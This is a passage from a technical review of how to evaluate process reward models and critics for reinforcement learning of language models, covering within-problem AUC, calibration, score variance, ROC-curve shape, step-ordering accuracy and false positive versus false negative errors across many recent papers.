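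The gap also appears outside coding. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether a measure of language models' certainty during reasoning predicts correct answers. The AUC was 0.799 when attempts at different questions were pooled, but only 0.583 for attempts at the same question.

Measuring discrimination within problems requires several attempts at each problem by the same policy. Shi and Assunção had only one attempt per model, so their within-issue comparisons were between different models. Predicting from the model's identity alone gave an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for the programs that read the attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. A score based on difficulty alone reached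 a pooled AUC of up to 0.945 but, necessarily, 0.500 within a task. Monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task early in an attempt and improved later.

Part of that poor early result may be unavoidable. Suppose that early in an attempt the policy's prefixes have true values of either 0.55 or 0.45, equally often. Even a perfect value function gets an AUC of only 0.55 on them, because most of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet. AUC measured against final outcomes therefore has a ceiling, which is low for early prefixes. Before rejecting a PRM for a low score on early prefixes, an evaluator should estimate the ceiling by sampling rollouts from those same prefixes.

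Only problems with both successful and failed attempts count towards the within-problem AUC. A policy with a 90% success rate produces both in 34% of groups of four attempts and 81% of groups of sixteen. The evaluator can weight these problems equally or by their number of success-failure pairs. Weighting by pairs favours problems that the policy solves about half the time.

### Holding the policy fixed, or the prompt

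The same kind of confound arises in *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), but across policies rather than problems. V0 predicts how likely a policy is to solve a prompt before the policy has written anything. It learns about the policy in context, from 256 of the policy's past prompts and their outcomes. When the training data come from policies of very different strength, a predictor can lower its error just by learning which policies are strong, while ignoring the prompt.

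The paper therefore reports two measures. Within-context AUC measures how often, for a fixed policy checkpoint, prompts it usually solves score above prompts it usually fails. A predictor that uses only the policy's strength gets 0.5. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the predictor correctly identifies which of two checkpoints does better on a given prompt, so a predictor that uses only the prompt's difficulty does no better than chance.

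The two measures can disagree sharply. During the training of one 4-billion-parameter model, V0 and a conventional value model had nearly the same within-context AUC (0.904 and 0.898). But V0's pairwise accuracy was 0.884 and the value model's was 0.600, so the value model was much worse at tracking the policy as it improved. On prompts that neither had seen in training, V0's within-context AUC fell to 0.689 and the value model's to 0.512, which suggests that the value model had mostly memorised which prompts were hard.

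V0's within-context AUC is easy to confuse with the within-problem AUC, but it compares different prompts. In the example of easy and hard problems, the scorer that uses only the difficulty would get a within-context AUC of 1, because the policy usually solves the easy problems and usually fails the hard ones. A high within-context AUC supports V0's actual uses, which include deciding how many attempts to make at each prompt. It is not evidence that a model can distinguish between attempts at the same prompt, and V0 isn't meant to do that, since it makes its prediction before any attempt exists.

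### SWE-RM: equal selection, unequal training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) examines which measurements predict whether a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. Its reward models score whole coding attempts rather than individual steps, so the findings apply to PRMs only by analogy. Each model takes as input everything an agent did on a software issue, along with the final patch, and is asked whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes" as against "no".

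The study began with two early models, verifier A and verifier B. When used to choose among several attempts, A improved the share of issues resolved by 4.7% and B by 4.5%. But when used as rewards in training, A supported smooth improvement, while B made training unstable and eventually led to collapse. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its ECE was about a third as large.

Shum and colleagues conclude that discrimination and calibration are both crucial for training. The comparison clearly supports a more modest conclusion, that gains from selection are not enough to justify choosing a reward model for training. A had both the better AUC and the better calibration, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. The two verifiers were also trained on different mixtures of data, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

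The paper's theoretical support for its conclusion is inconclusive. It argues that calibrated scores, which match success rates, give the same average policy update as the true outcomes. The scorer based only on difficulty is a counterexample. It is perfectly calibrated, but its average update is zero, whereas the policy would still learn something from the true outcomes. Calibration makes scores and outcomes agree on average among attempts with the same score, but those attempts contain different steps, and the update depends on which steps led to success.

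The paper argues that a fraction 1 − AUC of success–failure pairs push the policy in the wrong direction. But its AUC pools 32 attempts at each of 500 issues, so at most 0.2% of the pairs compare attempts at the same issue. Training used GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with those of its group, here 16 attempts at the same problem. The gap of 0.095 between the two verifiers' AUCs could therefore come from recognising bad attempts, which would help training, or only from recognising hard issues. In a plot of scores for eight randomly chosen issues, A gave resolved attempts high scores and unresolved ones low scores, while B's scores for the two overlapped, which suggests that A is better at recognising bad attempts. Within-issue AUCs for both verifiers would have tested this directly.

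A cleaner experiment would recalibrate B's scores with a strictly increasing function, then train on them again. This would keep the scores in the same order, and so leave the AUC unchanged, which means any improvement would be due to calibration. Another option would be to train a policy on each of two models from the paper that had AUCs of 0.734 and 0.738 on attempts by the same agent but ECEs of 0.157 and 0.541. Comparing the two policies would come close to isolating the effect of calibration.

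The final model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The table compares it with an earlier verifier, SWE-Gym, on two agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Verifier | AUC | ECE | Resolved in one attempt | Resolved with best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.6% | 51.2% |
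| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-Gym | 0.752 | 0.283 | 67.0% | 65.4% |

On the Flash agent's attempts, the AUCs of SWE-RM and SWE-Gym's verifier differ by only 0.007, yet selection with SWE-RM gains more than ten points and selection with SWE-Gym gains nothing. This could be because much of a pooled AUC comes from telling hard issues from easy ones, which doesn't help in choosing among attempts at one issue. SWE-Gym's verifier may also do worse because it can read only about 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited their own model to that length, it could score just 12.5% of attempts.

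In the main training experiment, the reward was the SWE-RM score, with 1 added if the patch passed the tests and 0.5 subtracted if the agent didn't finish. The trained agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. Training on the SWE-RM score alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final result, so the three-point gain came from combining the score with test results.

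The combined reward also keeps the scorer's worst mistakes from putting a failing patch ahead of a passing one. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a patch that passes the tests earns at least 1 and one that fails earns at most 1. The score therefore mainly ranks attempts with the same test result. The AUC doesn't measure that ranking, since it only compares passes with failures.

Another agent was trained with a "poorly calibrated" reward model that was about as good as SWE-RM at selection. This agent did far worse than the one trained on the SWE-RM score alone on all four further benchmarks, for instance 12.0% against 20.4% on SWE-bench Live and 15.0% against 31.3% on Terminal Bench. The label "poorly calibrated" is somewhat misleading, because the reward model also had a lower AUC and was trained on 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. The result is a second reason not to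 rely on selection gains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

### Scores that barely differ

Even a perfect ranking of the attempts at every prompt doesn't guarantee fast learning, because their scores may barely differ. The within-prompt score variance measures this spread. It is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's attempts at a prompt and their mean. If two successes score 0.52 and 0.51 and two failures score 0.50 and 0.49, the AUC is 1 and the variance is 0.000125. If the successes score 0.9 and 0.8 and the failures score 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC is still 1, but the variance is 0.125, a thousand times larger.

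Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance in a reward model's scores slows learning, however accurate the model is. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this minimum tenfold. The result applies to plain policy gradients with very small steps. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the variance, so variances are only comparable between reward models on the same scale. Even then, a model can have low variance if it uses most of its range on outputs that the policy hardly ever produces.

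They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained to write better responses to general prompts. A strong reward model served as the true reward. One of the rewards used in training ranked every pair of responses exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.111. Another, trained on the policy's own responses, ranked only 66% of pairs of such responses correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training on the perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate one. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256.

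Across the six reward models in the experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. The negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate models, because six models are very few and the one whose variance was deliberately reduced helps make accuracy look harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that with longer training on an imperfect model, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall.

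High variance isn't sufficient either. In another experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, since the same model can give widely varying scores to one policy's responses and similar scores to another's. An evaluator therefore has to measure variance on attempts by the policy to be trained.

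GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of this difference. The bunched scores above become advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, and the spread-out ones become ±1.13 and ±0.85. But the division also enlarges noise. If four attempts all fail for equally bad reasons and score 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as those for real differences in quality. The within-problem AUC excludes such groups because they contain no success, so it can't detect this problem. A useful extra check is to compare the spread of scores in groups where every attempt fails with the spread in mixed groups.

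### The top of the ROC curve

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, show exactly what the AUC does and doesn't determine about selection. They consider a single problem, which avoids the difficulties of pooling. If the policy succeeds with probability p, then choosing the better-scored of two attempts improves on a single attempt by

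p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1)

For best-of-2, then, the success rate depends on the scorer only through its AUC. With more attempts, the shape of the ROC curve also matters. In the limit of large N, only the curve's slope at the origin matters, where the threshold is so high that almost no attempts pass. If that slope is k, the success rate of best-of-N approaches kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Suppose half of the attempts succeed (p = 0.5), and compare three hypothetical scorers. The first ranks half of the failures below everything else but doesn't separate the other failures from the successes. The second ranks half of the successes above everything else but doesn't separate the other successes from the failures. The third matches the second, except that it gives 1% of failures, or one attempt in 200, the highest score of all.

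| Scorer | AUC | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds out bad attempts | 0.75 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Spots good attempts | 0.75 | 62.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Spots good attempts, but loves 1% of failures | 0.74 | 62.1% | 91.7% | 0.7% |

The scorers perform almost the same at best-of-2. At best-of-16, the one with the hidden flaw looks far better than the one that weeds out bad attempts, but at best-of-1,000 it is nearly always wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever success rates an evaluator observes up to some number of attempts, other scorers would give almost the same rates up to that point and then approach either 0% or 100%, provided the original scorer's limit is below 100%. The success rate can fall with more attempts only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere, as it does for the scorer that rates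 1% of failures very highly.

Their experiments on mathematics problems show a milder form of the same pattern. On one grade-school word problem, several verifiers gave nearly identical results up to best-of-3 and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few attempts, but their performance diverged with more.

The same mathematics helps explain how A and B could be equally good at selection but not in training. Choosing one attempt from a large group depends mostly on the top of the curve, while a group-relative update also uses the scores of all the other attempts. But the top matters more as training goes on. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the reward is 1 for attempts above a score threshold and 0 for the rest, the optimal policy approaches the original policy with every attempt below the threshold removed, as the penalty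 for moving away from the original policy shrinks to zero. They cautiously suggest that the slope at the origin may therefore limit what training can achieve with an imperfect scorer.

Small validation sets provide little evidence about this part of the curve. With 100 attempts at the problem, an evaluator has a 61% chance of seeing none of the failures that the flawed scorer ranks highest. During training, a policy samples far more attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score best.

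## Ranking alternative next steps from the same point

From each prefix a policy takes only one next step, so it can make a step more likely only by making the alternatives less likely. When an algorithm uses PRM scores as one-step advantages, the expected update to the logit of step a after prefix s is

Σ_b π(a | s) π(b | s) × [score after a − score after b]

where b runs over the other possible next steps. Every term compares two steps from the same prefix. In the fraction problem with exact scores, the correct expansion gets 0.6 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.024 from the comparison with the restatement and 0.6 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.096 from the comparison with the botched expansion. Together they make up its update of +0.12. If the PRM ranks a pair the wrong way round, that pair's term has the wrong sign.

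Step-ordering accuracy is the share of such pairs that the PRM ranks in the same order as their true values, with tied scores counting as half. Random scores get 50%. Top-choice accuracy is how often the PRM gives its highest score to the most valuable of several next steps. Random scores get 20% when there are five steps to choose from.

Global metrics hardly measure how well a scorer ranks alternative next steps from the same point. A pooled AUC mostly compares attempts at different problems, and even a within-problem AUC compares attempts that may have diverged many steps earlier. Explained variance, the usual check for value functions, has the same weakness. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the scorer's mean squared error to the variance of the true values. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.3 between problems and 0.1 between alternative steps from the same prefix. A scorer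 that gets each problem's average right and ignores the steps explains 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90% of the variance, but its step-ordering accuracy is 50%. Such a scorer would still make a good baseline.

### Running the test

An evaluator can measure step-ordering accuracy in five steps:

1. Sample attempts from the current policy, with the same settings as in training, and cut them at random points to get prefixes.
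2. Sample several next steps from the policy at each prefix. This draws pairs with the same probabilities as in the formula above.
3. Let the policy write K rollouts after each step. The share that succeed is the step's estimated value.
4. Discard pairs whose estimated values are too close to call, and record how many there were.
5. Score each step with the PRM, then compute pairwise and top-choice accuracy. Pairs from one problem are not independent, so margins of error should come from resampling whole problems.

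*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable filter for the fourth step, although it applies the filter to neighbouring points in an attempt. The method divides the gap between two estimates by its standard error and keeps the pair if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1 is lenient, because about 32% of pairs with no true difference pass it and get random labels. About 5% of such pairs pass a threshold of 2.

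Either threshold can discard a lot of data because many steps make no difference. In the PPO runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the estimates at neighbouring points were identical in about a third of cases at the first checkpoint and half at the last. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps had little or no advantage. The evaluator therefore needs to start with many more prefixes than the test will use. The resulting accuracy applies only to choices that clearly matter.

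### How many rollouts a label needs

The standard error of an estimated value V is √(V(1 − V)/K). At V = 0.5 it is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.03 with 256. The gap between two estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, so the gap reaches two standard errors when

K ≈ 8V(1 − V) / gap²

For values near 0.5, a gap of 0.2 between two steps equals two standard errors at about 50 rollouts per step. A gap of 0.1 needs about 200, and a gap of 0.05 about 800. Near 0.9, where outcomes vary less, a gap of 0.1 needs only about 72. However, with values near 0.5 and 200 rollouts per step, a true gap of 0.1 passes a filter of two standard errors only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 400 rollouts per step.

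A test with 200 prefixes, five next steps at each and 200 rollouts per step needs 200,000 rollouts, or 100 million tokens if each rollout has 500. Kazemnejad and colleagues mention speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At that speed, the test would take less than six hours. Longer attempts or repeated checks need far more compute. Wang and colleagues generated about 5.9 million continuations to compare two value networks at five checkpoints. Rollouts also require returning to the prefix, which is easy for text but can be hard for an agent that has already changed something outside its context.

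Using fewer rollouts makes a good scorer look worse. Suppose two steps have values of 0.55 and 0.45, and a scorer always ranks them correctly. With 200 rollouts per step, the scorer agrees with the order estimated from the rollouts 98% of the time. With eight rollouts it agrees only 69% of the time, and with three only 63%, even after the evaluator drops ties.

Top-choice accuracy suffers more, because the step with the highest estimate is often just the one with the luckiest rollouts. Suppose one of five next steps has a value of 0.6 and the others 0.5. If the evaluator estimates each value from eight rollouts and breaks ties at random, the best step ranks first only 35% of the time. A perfect scorer would therefore get 35%, not far above the 20% for random scores. With 256 rollouts per step, it would get about 96%.

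The winning estimate is also too high. If all five steps had a value of 0.5, the highest of the five estimates would average 0.70 with eight rollouts each, so a scorer that correctly gave that step 0.5 would seem to underrate it by 0.2. One remedy is to estimate the value of the scorer's top-ranked step from rollouts and subtract the average value of all the sampled steps, rather than try to find the true best step. This gain is unbiased even with few rollouts, because the scorer's ranking doesn't depend on them.

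### How well critics rank steps

*VinePPO*, which Kazemnejad and colleagues first released in October 2024, was an early demonstration of the problem. They sampled five next steps from the same prefix, estimated each one's value from 256 rollouts, and checked whether PPO's value network scored the best step highest. The network's explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, but its accuracy at picking the best step was near chance for most of training and improved only slightly. Noisy labels are unlikely to be the main reason, because VinePPO's own estimates, which use only nine rollouts by default, picked the best step with high accuracy.

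The value network's individual scores were better than its rankings. By the end of training, about 65% of its scores were within 0.05 of the reference value. Its errors grew over the course of an attempt, which Kazemnejad and colleagues tentatively attribute to memorisation, since early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. Rollout estimates became more accurate towards the end of an attempt, when the policy's behaviour is more predictable. A test that used only early prefixes would therefore overstate the value network's accuracy.

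Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, compared pairs of actions in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. At random points in the game, they tried each action the policy had proposed and estimated its chance of success from three continuations. PPO's critic agreed with these estimates on which action was better in 57% of the 195 pairs where the estimates differed. Its true accuracy is probably higher, because estimates from three continuations are very noisy.

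The critic's accuracy depended heavily on how far apart its two scores were. The median gap was only 0.008. The critic was right on 53% of pairs in the half with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic got 11 of these right.

Wang and colleagues estimated the chance of success from 128 continuations at nine points in each attempt by an 8-billion-parameter model, then checked whether the critic's score moved in the same direction as that estimate between neighbouring points. The two agreed 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one attempt, the model correctly stated that sin²x = 0, then falsely claimed that x = 0 is the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's score rose by 0.036.

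This agreement differs from step-ordering accuracy. A critic whose scores rose steadily through every attempt would miss every fall in value, but could still rank the alternatives at each prefix perfectly. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports a real case of this difference. Its score for coding agents is suitable for comparing attempts cut off at the same length, but not as a general process reward, which has to be comparable across different points of one attempt. The level of chance is also less clear for this agreement than for step-ordering accuracy, because if 60% of the true changes were rises, a critic whose scores always rose would be right 60% of the time.

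### Why critics become flat

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, explain part of the weakness by the way PPO trains its critic. When the only reward comes at the end, the critic typically learns to predict the same outcome R from every prefix of an attempt. If its scores at the T prefixes are v₁ to v_T, with average v̄, its squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

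The second part penalises any variation in the critic's scores within the attempt. Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 and the attempt succeeds. A critic that tracks these values exactly has an error of 0.31, while one that gives 0.5 throughout has an error of 0.25.

Wang and colleagues derive that, over enough attempts through the same prefixes, predicting the true values would still give the critic the lowest average error. But a policy rarely generates the same long prefix twice, so the critic has to generalise from single outcomes. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, so training on them changes the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction and makes their scores more alike.

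In one set of experiments, PPO's critic became better at separating successful attempts from failing ones, but its scores varied less within each attempt. An evaluator who tracked only the AUC would have seen steady improvement. Training the critic on just three well-separated prefixes per attempt raised the AUC and also increased how much scores varied within an attempt.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar fault in a PPO critic. The critic's value did not fall at the step containing the error that later led to a contradiction. The value rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that had produced it. If the score doesn't fall at the faulty step, it does little to steer the policy toward a sound alternative there.

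### Ordering errors with an exact simulator

In some environments, a simulator can supply the true order of the possible next steps without any rollouts. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. They used several hand-written rewards to score the actions available in difficult states, then compared those scores with each action's true one-step recovery value.

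One reward was based on which lines were overloaded and by how much, and it misordered none of the pairs with different true values. Another counted only the overloads that an action removed, and it misordered 25% of them. This count gives no credit for greatly reducing an overload without removing it, so it often scores unequal actions the same. Ties seem to count as errors, because an accept-or-reject reward, which can't rank the accepted actions, had a 100% error rate. If ties got half credit, its error rate would be 50%.

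Zhou and colleagues then used the rewards in GRPO on the nine hardest scenarios. The untrained model brought the grid back to safety in 77.8% of runs. Training on the full reward raised this to 84.4%, and training on the count lowered it to 66.7%. Each trained model's figure comes from only 45 runs, and the 95% interval for the full reward is 71% to 92%, so its gain over the untrained model is uncertain on these scenarios alone. On 15 held-out scenarios, the model trained on the full reward succeeded in 14 and the untrained model in 9. The rewards differed in the size of their scores as well as in their ranking of next steps, so ranking may not explain the whole difference in results.

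### Training on order instead of separate labels

A PRM trained on a separate label for each step may get little information about how alternative steps rank. Math-Shepherd gives a step the hard label "good" if at least one of eight rollouts from it succeeds. A step whose rollouts succeed 90% of the time almost always gets that label, but a step whose rollouts succeed only 30% of the time also gets it in 94% of cases.

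Li and Li train their Process Q-value Model (PQM) on comparisons between steps. The loss pushes the score of each correct step above the scores of earlier correct steps in the same attempt, and above those of all the wrong steps by a margin ζ. For the correct step at position t, with score Q_t, the loss is

−log [ exp(Q_t) / (Σ_c exp(Q_c) + Σ_w exp(Q_w + ζ)) ]

Here c runs over the correct steps through t, plus a starting score of 0, and w runs over the wrong steps. Suppose two correct steps score 1 and 2, a wrong step scores −1, and ζ is 4. The loss for the second correct step is 1.44. Lowering the wrong step's score to −3 cuts the loss to 0.63, even though the wrong step already scored below both correct ones.

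Li and Li tested PQM by best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems. With 128 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PQM reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for a PRM trained on the same data to classify each step separately. The gains were only two to three points on solutions from two smaller models. In an ablation on one of the smaller models, accuracy was 44.6% with a margin of 4 and 36.4% with no margin.

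PQM learns the order of earlier and later steps in one attempt, so its training data don't indicate which of two alternatives from the same prefix is better. Using it to reward progress could even cause harm, because the loss requires a later correct step to score higher than an earlier one. A correct restatement of the problem would therefore count as progress.

*MedCoast* (2026), a system for answering biomedical questions, uses comparisons that match the test more closely. It builds a tree of reasoning steps and trains its PRM on pairs of prefixes with the same parent, taking account of how much they differ in quality. A prefix's quality combines the share of its continuations that reach a correct answer with how close the prefix is to one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the PRM can't reduce it by learning which questions are hard. However, adding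 a constant to the scores of all prefixes with the same parent leaves the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate enough to use as a baseline. *MedCoast* uses its PRM to choose among continuations, and it remains to be tested whether this kind of training also makes a PRM better for reinforcement learning.

### Can a poor ranker train a good policy?

Policies often improve a great deal even when their critics can barely rank steps. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary PPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%, although its critic did no better than chance at tracking changes in value. One could conclude that critics don't need to order steps accurately as long as training also uses outcome rewards.

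However, these runs used λ = 1, so the critic was only a baseline and its ranking errors could not bias the update. *S3AC* (2026) found that a critic's scores before the first step tracked the success rates of different prompts, which is useful for a baseline. Kazemnejad and colleagues also used λ = 1 because it worked best among the values they tried, from 0.95 upwards. We would expect this result if the critic's scores for individual steps were mostly noise.

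The same point limits what *TPPO* shows about ranking. Its critic adds up a small contribution from each token and converts the total to a probability. With the policy held fixed, it predicted the direction of value changes 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Policies trained with it averaged 45.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, 8.4 points above PPO. But the main runs again used λ = 1, so the direct benefit must have come from a less noisy baseline, not from better ranking.

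Critic errors may do more harm when the scores assign credit to individual steps. *LightningRL* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text in blocks, reports that adding a value network and GAE cut GSM8K accuracy from 90.3% to 80.7%. The paper conjectures that critic errors often reversed the sign of the advantage, but leaves measuring this to future work.

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence for weak rankers. When the agent chose among four proposed actions using the critic's score for the resulting state, it completed 70.4% of tasks, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common proposal. They then trained the policy for one epoch on the critic's preferences alone, with no task reward. A learned model predicted the result of each action. This training raised the success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%, whereas training on the most common proposal gave 56.9%.

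A critic with a measured accuracy of 57% was good enough to improve the policy, at least over one epoch. It was much more accurate when its scores were far apart, and those pairs have the most influence on choices or updates that depend on the size of the scores. Pairwise accuracy understates the usefulness of such a critic because it counts every pair equally. An evaluator should therefore also report accuracy by the size of the score gap, along with the gain in value from following the scorer's choices. Gao and colleagues account for gap size in their full training method by weighting each comparison according to how often comparisons with similar gaps had matched real outcomes.

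Outcome rewards offer some protection when an algorithm adds a step-level bonus with weight α. The combined signal favours the worse of two steps only if α times its lead in PRM score exceeds the better step's lead in true value. Suppose the PRM scores the restatement at 0.95 and the correct expansion at 0.9, a lead of 0.05, but the restatement's true value is 0.2 lower. Training would then favour the restatement only if α were above 4. If the true difference were 0.02, an α above 0.4 would be enough. The danger therefore depends on how much higher the PRM scores the worse step, which a count of misordered pairs doesn't measure.

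## Which errors do the most damage: size, direction and pattern

Two PRMs with the same error rate can have very different effects on a training run. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the direction of the errors. False positives, bad steps that a PRM scores as good, steer the policy toward flawed reasoning, while false negatives, good steps that it scores as bad, mostly slow the search. The argument has three premises: false positives limit best-of-N more severely than false negatives do, existing PRMs lean toward false positives, and the same asymmetry holds in reinforcement learning. The paper proves only the premise about best-of-N.

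### The ceiling on best-of-N

Suppose a PRM simply accepts or rejects each attempt, and best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. Let p be the policy's success rate, a the share of bad attempts that the PRM accepts, and b the share of good attempts that it rejects. With enough attempts the PRM almost certainly accepts at least one, so accuracy approaches the share of accepted attempts that are good:

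p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

With no false negatives, this becomes p / (p + (1 − p)a). If p = 0.2 and a = 0.3, then out of every 100 attempts, the PRM accepts 20 good ones and 24 bad ones. Accuracy then can't exceed 20/44, or about 45%, however many attempts the policy makes. False negatives alone don't create this limit. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, accuracy is 92% with 16 attempts and 99% with 32, compared with 97% and 99.9% for a perfect scorer.

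The theorem treats each kind of error separately, but when both occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling. With a = b = 0.3, the PRM accepts 14 good and 24 bad attempts per 100, and the ceiling drops from 45% to 37%. The ceiling depends only on p and the ratio (1 − b)/a, which for this scorer is the slope at the origin that Dorner and colleagues study. Halving the share of good attempts accepted therefore lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the share of bad attempts accepted. The claim that false negatives only slow convergence holds for a scorer that never accepts a bad attempt, and no existing PRM comes close to that.

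### Which way existing PRMs err

Agrawal and colleagues compare five models on PRMBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect reasoning steps. The last column below gives the formula's result when 20% of the candidate next steps are good.

| Model | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected | Overall PRMBench score | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% | 65.5 | 26% |
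| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% | 60.0 | 23% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% | 64.3 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% | 66.8 | 33% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% | 50.5 | 33% |

Four of the five PRMs accept bad steps more often than they reject good ones. GenPRM has the opposite bias and the worst overall score, but its implied ceiling is tied for the highest. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias toward accepting steps to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of solutions are, and a PRM trained to label each step separately learns to favor the label "correct".

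The size of the bias depends on the test. On ProcessBench, Qwen's model seems to catch 71% of the flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and 55% of those to olympiad problems. These figures are correct only if the column labels in the paper's table are reversed, as the paper's text implies.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM on pairs of steps that share a prefix, teaching it to score the good step above the bad one. For harder examples, it uses later steps from the same solution as bad next steps, because they don't yet follow from the prefix. Applied to Qwen's model, PRISM cut the share of bad steps accepted from 69% to 47% but raised the share of good steps rejected from 4% to 13%.

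Agrawal and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on each version of the PRM.

| Benchmark | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Olympiad | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the other differences are small in absolute terms. The AMC scores, for example, correspond to 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83. The comparison includes no margins of error or figures for the untrained policy, so it doesn't show whether either PRM improved the policy.

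The PRISM result also doesn't isolate the effect of false positives, because PRISM changes how the PRM ranks steps, which itself matters for GRPO. A false-positive rate also depends on the threshold for calling a score "good", and GRPO uses no threshold. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would usually lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate without changing any advantages. A bad attempt can mislead GRPO if it scores too high relative to the others in its group.

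### Random errors in training

The best-of-N theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. Suppose again that the PRM accepts every good attempt and a random 30% of bad ones. With best-of-N, the chance of picking a good attempt stalls at 45% because four in five samples are always bad. In training, a good attempt gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets 0.3 on average, so the policy keeps shifting toward good attempts and can in principle reach 100% good attempts.

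When both kinds of error occur, at rates a and b, the difference in average reward is 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) bases a theory of noisy rewards on J. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that training collapses if J is negative and that perfect learning is possible if J is positive. Both error rates affect J equally, so if errors are random, neither kind is inherently worse in the long run.

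GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates an asymmetry during training, which can go in either direction. The table shows how much higher the average advantage is for good attempts than for bad ones in a large group.

| Reward | 20% of attempts good | 80% of attempts good |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% random false positives | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 30% random false negatives | 2.0 | 1.4 |

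Random false positives weaken the training signal more than random false negatives do while the policy mostly fails, and less once it mostly succeeds. False negatives also produce more groups in which every attempt gets zero reward, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. With a 20% success rate and eight attempts per problem, 30% false negatives raise the share of such groups from 17% to 30%. *TinyV* (2025) found that removing false negatives in real training runs reduced the number of such groups, especially early on.

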